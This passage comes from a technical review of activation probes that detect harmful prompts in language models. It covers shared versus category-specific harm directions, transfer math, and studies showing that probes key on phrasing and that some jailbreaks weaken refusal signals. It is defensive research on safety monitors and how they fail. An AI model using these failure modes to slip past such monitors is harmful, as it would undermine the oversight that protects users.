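Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. The variation in harmfulness directions is evidence against a single harm axis. The consistency of the refusal directions suggests that a refusal probe may transfer more widely than a harm probe, although this is an inference from the directions, not a measured transfer score. If the team trained its hate speech and fraud probe at the last prompt token, the probe might catch cyberattack requests simply because the model is about to refuse them too.

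A probe that detects refusal rather than harmfulness would tend to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones the team most needs to catch. It would also flag harmless requests that the model is about to refuse by mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its harmfulness signal. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a prompt is closer to the cluster of harmful prompts or the cluster of harmless ones. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, the Qwen2 version was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Because a probe can score well on a held-out category by detecting refusal, the team should also check it on requests that the model answers.

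There is a possible reason why refusal directions vary less. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use just before the answer begins. The measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Ten directions with equal variance and none elsewhere would give 10. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B, the ratio at that token was between 8.6 and 14.7. At tokens within the text it was above 33 in the three models for which there is a comparison. With so few dimensions in use, directions for different kinds of refusal have less room to differ.

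Refusal also seems to form late in training. The cosine between Olmo 3's refusal direction and the corresponding direction in its base model is only 0.155, so most of the refusal direction forms after the base stage. If that later training teaches similar apologies for every kind of request, we would expect the refusal directions for different kinds of request to be similar.

The small number of dimensions also makes high cosines less meaningful. As a baseline, Reblitz-Richardson generated random directions with the same pattern of variance as the activations. At the token before the answer, 5% of cosines in this baseline exceeded 0.41 in Olmo 3, 0.42 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. A cosine of 0.4 at this token could therefore be chance, though it would be strong evidence of a common component if the activations used thousands of dimensions.

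Unlike work that finds refusal uniform, the short preliminary post *refusal is complicated as hell an update* reports two almost orthogonal directions that control refusal for two different harm categories. It doesn't name the categories or give other details, so it only weakly supports the strong form of the case for category-specific directions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts. Six sets concern safety or content policy: two contain general harmful requests, and the other four cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Another four sets are unrelated to harm and contain requests that treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information, have no determinate answer or ask for something the model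 can't do. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for mistaken refusals.

The direction for each split was the average activation on 32 prompts that the model refused minus the average on 32 prompts that it answered. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between the directions for two splits was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain these low cosines, because directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.95 or more.

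These figures are weaker evidence about harm categories than they seem. Only 15 of the 55 pairs compare two of the safety and policy splits, and those splits were more similar to one another than to the rest. A low cosine between hate speech and a question with missing information is no evidence that hate speech and cyberattacks need separate labels. Ten of the 11 splits also used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes directions look more alike. As a rough indication of the size of this effect, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.53 among non-moral directions computed against one neutral pool, but only 0.26 among moral directions that each had matched neutral texts.

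The 11 directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations, despite the angles between them. At the highest strength, each one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The effects were similar partly because the model was refusing almost everything. At a lower strength, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 38% for the direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person to 82% for the one derived from professional advice.

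The directions also changed the model's reasons for refusing. When Joad and colleagues asked how to steal money from an old lady, a Gemma model steered with the direction from personal questions replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. Steered with the direction from crime requests, it said that stealing was wrong. A shared refusal component would explain both results, because strong enough steering along any direction that contains it will cause a refusal, while the rest of the direction affects the wording.

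Deleting directions had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction derived from general harmful requests, refusals in the safety splits collapsed, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the time in the four splits unrelated to harm. They also tested each direction on one pool of requests from all the splits. The figures below are the share of refusals that disappeared.

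| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 splits | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the collapse on the safety splits, since about 65% of the pool came from safety and policy splits. The last row fits the moderate form well, because mixing categories shrinks the parts specific to each category and leaves the shared part. But the mixture included examples from every split in the test, so the result doesn't show how well a direction would work on a kind of refusal left out of the mixture.

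Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part using sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Those for Gemma have 16,384 features per layer. For every split, they listed the 1,000 features with the largest increase in firing frequency from answered prompts to refused ones. In each of the three layers they examined, about 880 features were on all 11 lists, and only about 1,200 were on any list. They describe this as a core that all kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features for particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers.

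The overlap may look larger than it is, because a list of 1,000 can include many features that barely distinguish refusal. Joad and colleagues used only the top ten for steering. A shared feature may also respond to different things in different splits. When GPT-4 labelled features based on the prompts that activated them most, it described feature 7137 as detecting malware and doxxing requests in the crime split, but requests with missing attachments in another split.

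Some kinds of refusal seem separable. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to discuss the model's own instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Deleting features tied to the first cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left the other refusals at 100%. Deleting features tied to the second cut refusals about the model's instructions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. The study used only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind, and questions about the system prompt, like incomplete requests, are not a category of harm.

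### Seven harm categories during Olmo 3's training

Maruyama and Pace directly compared seven harm categories from BeaverTails in Olmo 3 7B: violence, drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime, hate speech, discrimination and privacy violation. They computed a direction for each category at 39 checkpoints, from the randomly initialised model to the finished instruction-tuned one. They also computed a general harm direction from an equal mixture of all seven.

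The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime were fairly similar, the privacy direction differed most clearly from the rest, and those for hate speech and discrimination lay in between. Maruyama and Pace found much the same order when they compared each category's direction with the general one. They conclude that the model has a shared harm component along with lasting structure for each category, which is the moderate form of the case for category-specific directions.

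This arrangement appeared early in training. Each category's similarity to general harm changed sharply in about the first 1,000 steps and then levelled off, while the similarities between categories changed mostly in the first 100,000 steps. Fine-tuning on example answers later brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm, but they remained apart. The team's two categories are therefore not equally good starting points, because fraud, which BeaverTails includes in financial crime along with hacking, is in the main cluster and hate speech is outside it.

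However, the high AUROCs in this study are misleading. The directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions very well even in the randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing about harm, probably because the two sets of prompts used different vocabulary. To check, Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. AUROC for some categories at early checkpoints then fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even before training, so the paraphrasing must have left other cues in place.

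Pairing AdvBench and HarmBench requests with harmless versions of the same sentences gave a more sensible result. The untrained model scored near chance on these pairs, and AUROC rose as training went on. Olmo 3 did learn something about harm, but the high scores on the original prompts can't show when or how much it learned.

The same problem affects the similarities between categories. The crime and violence categories already clustered together before any training, so some of their similarity must come from the wording of BeaverTails questions. Privacy may be an outlier because questions about personal data use a distinctive vocabulary. Training reorganised the geometry considerably, so the later similarities aren't just left over from the untrained model. But comparisons with Alpaca can't separate a category's harmfulness from its topic.

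### Removing the shared part

The most direct test of the moderate form is to remove the shared direction and check whether any harm signal remains. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, did this for 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They paired harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same topic and sentence form. For example, one pair consists of a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and the same request with heirloom tomatoes. They used 100 pairs for each category and another 100 drawn from all 11 categories.

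Park and colleagues computed a general harm direction v_g from the mixed pairs and a direction v_c from each category's pairs, both at the last instruction token. They then removed the part of each v_c along v_g, which left an estimate of r_c in the moderate form. They added this remainder to the activations of harmless Alpaca instructions and ran Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test. If r_c encoded only the topic, the model should have kept answering "No" when asked whether the instruction could cause harm.

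The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models call many harmless instructions harmful. In Qwen, the hate, harassment and violence remainder raised the share of harmless instructions called harmful by 60.6 percentage points. The remainders for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and tailored financial advice had little or no effect. The categories ranked similarly across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so the order is unlikely to be noise.

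The single-direction view predicts no harm signal in any of these remainders, so the results for hate speech and adult content are evidence against it. The result for malware and fraud is better news for the team, because it suggests that little of what makes those requests harmful lies outside the shared direction. However, cyberattacks also fall partly under illegal activity, which includes cybercrime as a subcategory and where the remainder had a small effect.

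Park and colleagues also scaled every remainder to the same length before adding it, so their experiment tests the effect of each remainder but not its size in the original direction. A large fraud remainder that represents only the topic of fraud could still add a lot of noise to the team's probe. A held-out test on cyberattack requests would measure the combined effect, but Park and colleagues steered models and did not score one category's direction on another's prompts.

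The remainders' effects on refusal did not match their effects on judgements of harm. Qwen's hate remainder, which had a large effect on judgements of harm, caused refusals for only 1.0% of harmless instructions. The illegal activity remainder raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but caused refusals for 7.1%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal, and is another reason not to measure the harm signal by refusals.

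### Room for a shared component

Most of this evidence is compatible with a shared axis, because directions that differ can still have a component in common. The team needs only a component large enough to rank cyberattack requests well. For example, Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions both detected harm well despite the wide angle between them. But both directions came from the same prompts, so this result doesn't show that training on one category carries over to another.

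The size of the common component depends partly on which harmless texts are used. The 55 nearly parallel probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* covered the same 11 categories as Park and colleagues' study, but used one shared set of harmless prompts instead of pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one. Their near-perfect alignment therefore overstates how much the categories have in common, and the category-specific parts in Park and colleagues' study do not show that the common component is small.

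The two views may also describe different layers of the same model. When Park and colleagues added a category remainder at one layer, activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, and moved further than when they added random directions at a right angle to it. A model could therefore detect hate speech and privacy violations separately, then combine the results into a more general signal. This is possible because two directions at a right angle in one layer aren't necessarily independent in later layers, as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) showed for several directions that each control refusal. A probe on a later layer might then transfer better than one on an earlier layer, even if both were trained on the same labels.

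The strong form has much less support. It requires categories that share no usable harm signal, and neither Maruyama and Pace nor Park and colleagues found any. Privacy violation looks like the best candidate because it was the outlier in Olmo 3, but it moved towards general harm during fine-tuning. Its remainder also had only a small effect in Park and colleagues' matched pairs, where differences in topic matter less.

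## What a partial transfer score can prove

Suppose the team's fraud probe has an AUROC of 0.94 on new fraud requests and 0.62 on a small set of cyberattack requests. Someone could cite the better-than-chance 0.62 as evidence for a shared harm axis, or the large drop as evidence for category-specific directions. To see what the scores support, we can calculate how well a probe would do if we knew exactly how harm shifts the activations.

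The linear model below does this. It is only an illustration, and it is far simpler than real activations. Theorists often use linear models to reason about probes. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) uses a more elaborate one, with normally distributed features, to study training on weak labels.

### A shared part and a category part

Let harmful text in category k shift the activations, compared with harmless text on the same subject, by

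a·u + b·v_k.

This is the moderate form of the category-specific view, with u as the shared direction and v_k as category k's own. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the strengths a and b are the same for every category. Activations also vary from text to text, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Setting b to 0 gives the single-direction view, and setting a to 0 gives the strong form of the category-specific view.

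With plenty of fraud examples, the team's mean-difference direction is d = a·u + b·v_fraud. Its AUROC depends on the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores, and on the spread (standard deviation) of the scores around those averages. The difference between the scores of a random harmful text and a random harmless one is normally distributed, with a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation of √2 times the spread. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

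AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 · spread)).

On new fraud requests, the gap is d · d = a² + b² and the spread is the length of d, which is √(a² + b²). The probe's score on its own category is therefore

Φ(√(a² + b²) / √2).

On cyberattack requests, only the shared part contributes to the gap, which shrinks to a². The spread stays the same, because v_fraud still adds its noise to every score. The score on the unseen category is

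Φ(a² / √(2(a² + b²))).

If a = 1 and b = 2, the AUROC falls from 0.94 on fraud to 0.62 on cyberattacks. If a = 2 and b = 1, it falls only to 0.90. Both probes score 0.94 on fraud, so a team that tested only on fraud could not tell the two cases apart.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) prove in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that the general formula holds for any direction whose scores are normally distributed. They also checked this assumption on activations from three language models and found that most score distributions were close to normal, with skewness between −0.5 and 0.5 in 73% of cases.

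### What the drop rules out

In this model, a score above 0.5 on cyberattacks rules out a = 0, and a score below that of a probe trained on cyberattacks rules out b = 0. A partial score therefore fits a mixture and is evidence against both extremes, but knowing only that a score is partial isn't enough to tell which extreme is closer.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train a classifier on brain scans from one situation and test it in another. In *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, Soto and Narasiwodeyar treat the result as inconclusive if accuracy in the new situation is above chance but significantly lower than in the original one. They tried the transfer test on a part of the visual cortex where earlier research had established that the coding of position and orientation depends on context. That test alone would have led them to conclude, wrongly, that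 the coding of position stayed the same when orientation changed.

The size of the drop is more informative. To use it, convert each AUROC to z = Φ⁻¹(AUROC), the point on the normal curve that corresponds to it. In the model,

z on the unseen category / z of a probe trained on that category = a² / (a² + b²).

For the team's scores, this ratio is 0.32 / 1.58, or 0.2, so the shared part accounts for a fifth of the squared length of the harm signal. If the score had fallen from 0.94 to 0.90 instead, the shared part would account for four fifths. The ratio is also the cosine of the angle between the two categories' directions.

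This estimate becomes unreliable when the probe trained on the unseen category is nearly perfect. Suppose the fraud probe scores 0.90 on cyberattacks. The shared part is 55% if a probe trained on cyberattacks scores 0.99, but only 41% if it scores 0.999, and few test sets are large enough to distinguish those two scores. Such high scores are common. In every task that Ying and colleagues tested, the best linear direction separated the class averages by more than 20 times the spread. That figure is inflated because they measured it on the same data they used to find the direction. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, recommend distance measures with no upper limit because of this problem with near-perfect scores. The team could report one such measure, the gap between class averages divided by the spread, instead of AUROC.

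### Adding training categories

If the team trains on K categories in equal amounts, the pooled direction is

d = a·u + (b/K)(v_1 + … + v_K),

and its squared length is a² + b²/K. The score on an unseen category becomes

Φ(a² / √(2(a² + b²/K))).

| Training categories (K) | Unseen category, a = 1, b = 2 | Training categories, a = 1, b = 2 | Unseen category, a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
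| 2 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

With a = 1 and b = 2, the unseen score rises to 0.71 with seven categories but can't exceed Φ(a/√2), which is 0.76. Adding categories removes irrelevant directions from the probe, but it can't add v_cyber, which appears only in cyberattack text. A probe trained on cyberattacks would score 0.94. A team whose curve flattens well below that level should label cyberattacks instead of more examples of other harms.

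The gap between trained and unseen categories shrinks when the score on unseen categories rises, but also when the score on trained categories falls. With seven categories, the pooled probe scores only 0.81 on the harms it trained on, so a small gap can mean that the probe has become mediocre at everything. A better comparison is between the unseen score and the score of a probe trained on the unseen category. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) uses this kind of score as a ceiling, computed by training the same type of probe on the evaluation data with cross-validation. For a probe that detects harmful replies, the ceiling was at least 0.984.

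The three views predict different curves:

- With a single direction, the curve is flat from the first category and sits at the ceiling, whether the ceiling is high or low.
- With fully separate directions, it is flat at 0.5.
- With a shared core, it rises and then levels off between 0.5 and the ceiling.

A curve that keeps climbing to the ceiling fits none of these. It suggests that the category parts overlap, so new training categories gradually supply the direction needed for the unseen one. A sudden jump when the team adds one category suggests that the unseen category overlaps with that one.

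It takes many training categories to see a plateau. In the model with a = 1 and b = 2, going from two categories to three raises the score by only 0.02, even though it can still rise by another 0.08. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested detectors for hidden instructions in the data that an assistant reads. Going from two training applications to three changed AUROC on new applications by at most 0.04, which is not enough to show a plateau.

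Truthfulness probes transfer better when they are trained on more datasets. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on one set of true and false answers. It was 82% accurate on that set but averaged only 54% on eight others. Probes trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on kinds of task not included in their training. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, and an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good results. We would expect this if dataset-specific directions were the main obstacle, since more examples from the same dataset don't cancel its direction.

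### Poor transfer with a shared direction, and good results without one

A test on a single pair of categories can make a shared direction look almost absent. Suppose the shared part has size a = 1 and the category-specific part has size b = 5. A probe trained on one category then scores above 0.999 on that category and 0.56 on an unseen one, although a probe that used only the shared direction u would score 0.76 on both. The trained probe does worse on the unseen category because the direction it learns comes mostly from the category-specific part.

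*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. The paper concludes that a general direction exists and that training on one kind at a time had failed to find it.

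The joint probe shows that one direction can classify all of those domains, but not that it would work on a new domain. In the linear model with no shared part (a = 0), a category part of b = 10 and seven training categories, the pooled direction contains a seventh of each category part. That is enough for an AUROC of 0.996 on all seven, but its AUROC on an eighth category is 0.5. In their truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones, which would explain why steering along a general direction slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers. The team has to leave the test category out of training to distinguish a sum from a shared direction.

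They also found good evidence that some directions are specific to one domain. After deleting the more general directions, they trained new probes in each domain. These probes still classified their own domain accurately but were close to chance on the others. A good transfer score would not have revealed such directions, because a probe can transfer well through a shared direction while other directions carry extra information about a single domain.

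### How a shared set of harmless text creates similarity

So far, each category's harmless texts have matched its subject. Shah and colleagues instead used a single set of harmless texts for their 55 probes. A similar calculation shows how much similarity a shared set like this can create between unrelated categories.

Let the average activations m_k for the harmful categories be unit vectors at right angles to one another, so that the categories have nothing in common. Let the average harmless text be h, a vector of length r at a right angle to all of them. Each category's mean-difference direction is m_k − h. The dot product of two such directions is r², and each has a squared length of 1 + r², so their cosine is

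r² / (1 + r²).

The similarity is 0.5 when r is 1 and 0.8 when r is 2. It comes entirely from h, which the team subtracted from both averages.

The shared harmless set also raises transfer scores. When r is 2 and the noise is the same as before, a fraud probe tested on cyberattacks and the same harmless texts has a gap of 4 and a spread of √5, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. A strong shared harm signal (a = 2, b = 1) would produce the same score. But if m_cyber reflects only the subject of computer security, harmless questions about security have the same average as the cyberattack texts. If the team uses those questions as its harmless test set, the gap is 0 and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

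*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) measured this effect for mathematical concepts in four language models. When all the concepts shared one comparison set, the average cosine between their directions was 0.68 to 0.84. Replacing comparison texts on history, cooking and other subjects with general mathematics texts lowered the similarity only slightly, so comparison texts from the same broad field are not a close enough match.

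Gangloff subtracted the average over all concepts, which brings the mean cosine to about 0 by construction. Doing the same with harm categories would delete the shared direction the team is looking for, because the average over all the categories contains a·u. Subtracting matched harmless text for each category instead removes the subject but keeps the shared harm.

### Where the linear model breaks down

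Real categories of harm overlap. If the directions for fraud and cyberattacks have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0, the gap on cyberattacks becomes a² + 0.5b². With a = 1 and b = 2, the AUROC is then 0.83 instead of 0.62, and the formula for the shared part gives 60% instead of 20%. But only fraud and cyberattacks share this extra similarity, so it would not help with self-harm. Hacking requests mislabelled as fraud would raise the score in a similar way. Orgad and colleagues filtered out requests that belonged to both categories, which removes shared examples but not any similarity between the harms.

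A transfer score can also go below 0.5, which is impossible in the model. Ying and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.28 when they trained a truth probe on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest and tested it on ordinary statements. Such a score means the probe relies on a feature that points the opposite way in the new data, so it is evidence that the two domains are connected.

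Noise in real activations is much stronger in some directions than in others. If a = 2, b = 1, and the noise along v_fraud has a standard deviation of 3 in all texts, the mean-difference probe's score on cyberattacks drops from 0.90 to 0.78. A probe that gives noisy directions less weight, as linear discriminant analysis does, would score 0.92. The harm signal is the same for both probes, so a low transfer score may be due to the type of probe.

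Unequal noise also makes the angle between two directions a poor substitute for a transfer test. When Ying and colleagues compared pairs of logistic probes, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it explained at least 93%, but only 79% for mean-difference probes. To compute that version, a team testing transfer to cyberattacks would need labelled cyberattack examples, which it could use to measure transfer directly.

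Some harm signals may not be linear. Suppose half of the harmful texts in a category shift the activations by +2 along some direction and the other half shift them by −2. The average shift is 0, so even a mean-difference probe trained on that category would score 0.5, although a small neural network could learn that both extremes are harmful. A low ceiling is therefore a reason to try a nonlinear detector before concluding that the language model has no signal.

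### Testing each pair in both directions

Training on fraud and testing on cyberattacks can give a different score from the reverse. In the linear model, the AUROC of a probe trained on category j and tested on category k is

Φ(|d_k| cos θ / √2),

where |d_k| is the strength of the harm signal in the tested category and θ is the angle between the two directions. Let fraud have a = 2 and b = 1, and cyberattacks a = 1 and b = 1. The fraud probe scores 0.74 on cyberattacks, while the cyberattack probe scores 0.84 on fraud. The difference arises only because fraud has the stronger signal. If the team converts both scores to z and divides each by the z of a probe trained on the tested category, the result is 0.63 both times.

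van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, found the same effect in simulated brain scans. Even when two datasets contained an identical pattern, classifiers transferred better from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one, by more than ten percentage points when the noise levels were very different. An average of the two directions would hide this. In a study of image models, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), the correlation between a transferred probe's predictions and the correct values was 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other.

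A difference that remains after this correction may mean that one category is broader than the other. Suppose "illegal activity" consists of seven equally common parts, one of which is hacking, and each has its own direction with a = 1 and b = 2. A probe trained on the whole category scores 0.81 on hacking, but a probe trained on hacking scores only 0.67 on the whole category. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. A probe trained on a broad fraud category should therefore transfer better than one trained only on fake invoices.

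### Matching harmless text to each category

For each category, the team needs a separate set of harmless texts that match the harmful ones in subject and style, for both training and testing. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair each prompt with both a harmful and a harmless reply. A probe that recognises only the topic of the prompt scores at chance on these sets.

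It also helps to measure how similar a category is to itself when its direction is computed from separate data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from shared voices and disappeared when the two directions being compared came from different speakers. In those comparisons, two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, and directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. The 0.60 is nearly as high as these recordings allow, though it would look moderate without the 0.65 for comparison. For harm categories, the team can split both the harmful and the harmless texts into halves and compare directions computed from different halves.

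### Drawing a coverage curve

To draw the curve, the team trains on one category of harm, then two, then four and so on, always testing on the same held-out category, in this case cyberattacks. It should average the scores over different choices of training categories, because otherwise the curve would jump wherever a category similar to cyberattacks was added. It should then repeat this with other held-out categories.

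The total number of training examples should stay the same as categories are added. With few examples, chance errors in the averages add noise to the probe. If the activations vary in 100 directions and the team has 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, the unseen score for a = 2 and b = 1 falls from 0.90 to about 0.83. If each new category added examples, these errors would shrink and the curve would rise even if variety made no difference.

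The linear model also gives a way to estimate the plateau before reaching it. After converting each unseen score to z,

1/z² = 2/a² + (2b²/a⁴) / K,

which is a straight line when plotted against 1/K. For a = 1 and b = 2, the values for one, two and four categories are 10, 6 and 4. Extending the line to 1/K = 0 gives 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

This only works if the scores are precise. With 30 harmful and 30 harmless test requests, an AUROC of 0.62 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the rise from 0.62 to 0.66 from adding the second category. The team would need several hundred cyberattack test requests to draw a useful curve. With that many, it could also set some of them aside to train a cyberattack probe and measure the ceiling directly.

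## Do probes carry over harm or only wording?

A probe trained on harmful prompts might respond to how the prompts are phrased rather than to harm. The single-direction view, the category-specific view and the view in between all assume that it responds to harm. Suppose the team's fraud and hate speech examples are mostly questions that begin with "How do I", and its harmless examples are mostly commands such as "Write a poem". A probe that flags questions would score almost perfectly on new data of the same kind. It would also seem to transfer to cyberattacks if those examples were questions, and seem to fail if they were commands. Neither result would be evidence of how the model represents harm.

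### Training on questions, testing on commands

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this objection on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 500 prompts from each dataset. The malicious prompts came from seven datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and a BeaverTails test set. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and from two sets of factual questions. For each prompt, they took the last layer's activations at the last token. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

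When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one malicious dataset, and tested them on three other datasets. The ranges below cover all seven models.

| Malicious training data | Accuracy on the same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
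|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Larger models did not help. A probe trained on BeaverTails caught 13% of HarmBench on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 29% on the 8-billion version. Base models gave similar results to chat models, so safety training doesn't seem to be the cause either.

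Phrasing could explain much of this collapse. BeaverTails and ForbiddenQuestions consist largely of questions, while AdvBench, HarmBench and the harmless Alpaca data consist mostly of commands. A probe that had learned to flag questions would miss most harmful commands. It would also flag some of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which include questions such as "What is the difference between hardwood and softwood?" In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe did flag a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained with BeaverTails flagged 20.8% of Dolly and 16.5% of HarmBench.

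### Word counts, "make a bread" and paraphrases

To see how much a classifier can achieve with words alone, Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which see only how often each word or short sequence of words occurs. Such a classifier computes

log odds of harm = log(P(harmful) / P(harmless)) + Σ_w n_w · log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)),

where n_w is the number of times that w occurs in the prompt. If a word is 50 times as common in harmful prompts, each use of it adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the log odds. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most were above 95%.

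Word counts are therefore nearly enough to pass the usual test. So are activations from a model's first layer, where probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Olmo 3's activations also separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts before any training. But two classifiers can be equally accurate while using different information, so these results don't prove that probes on later layers rely on words.

Wang and colleagues tested that more directly by changing the content of harmful prompts and keeping their form. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote the cleaned prompts in different phrasing, and most of the false alarms disappeared. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca as the harmless training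 data:

| Test prompts | Accuracy, AdvBench | Accuracy, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Harmless content, original phrasing | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Harmless content, new phrasing | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmful content, new phrasing | not tested | not tested |

The probe clearly relies on phrasing. Testing whether it also responds to content would require paraphrasing the harmful prompts too. If it still flagged a reworded request for a bomb but not a reworded request for bread, it would be responding to what was requested.

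The training data also contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in training penalized the probes for relying on phrasing. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a better signal in the activations that probes trained on different data could learn. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were malicious, and 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they asked only about the original prompts, so the models could have used the same surface cues.

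Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found the cleaned prompts in the same clusters as the harmful ones. Their plots show only the directions along which activations vary most, and the harm signal may lie along other directions. In the 12 small models Llorente-Saguer studied, the harm direction was on average 82 degrees from the direction of greatest variation among harmless prompts, so a plot along that direction would barely show the harm signal.

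Their last test used the harmless prompts from XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words like "kill". But this example is also a how-to question, so a probe that flags questions would flag it even without the word "kill". Testing harmless questions without alarming words would help distinguish these two explanations.

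### Low accuracy with a good ranking

Accuracy at a fixed threshold can make a probe's ranking look much worse than it is. Suppose scores within each group of prompts are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 6 for the harmful training prompts. A threshold of 3, halfway between the means, classifies 99.9% of prompts correctly. If new harmful prompts have a mean score of 2, only Φ(2 − 3), or 16%, of them pass the threshold. Accuracy on harmful prompts drops by 84 percentage points, but AUROC drops by only 0.08, from 1.00 to Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

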